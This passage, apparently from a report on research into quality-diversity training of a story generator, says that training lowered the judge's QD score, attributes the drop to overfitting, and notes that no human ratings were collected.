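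Training lowered even the judge's own measure, the QD score. A single round lowered it by an average of 3.09 points out of 100 when it adjusted the whole model, and by 0.33 when it adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Repeated rounds lowered it further, with the best version averaging 78.7 against 84.1 without training. The researchers think the generator learned its examples too closely and lost the ability to produce new stories that could enter the archive. They report no human ratings for these runs, so it is unknown whether the stories became better or worse for readers.
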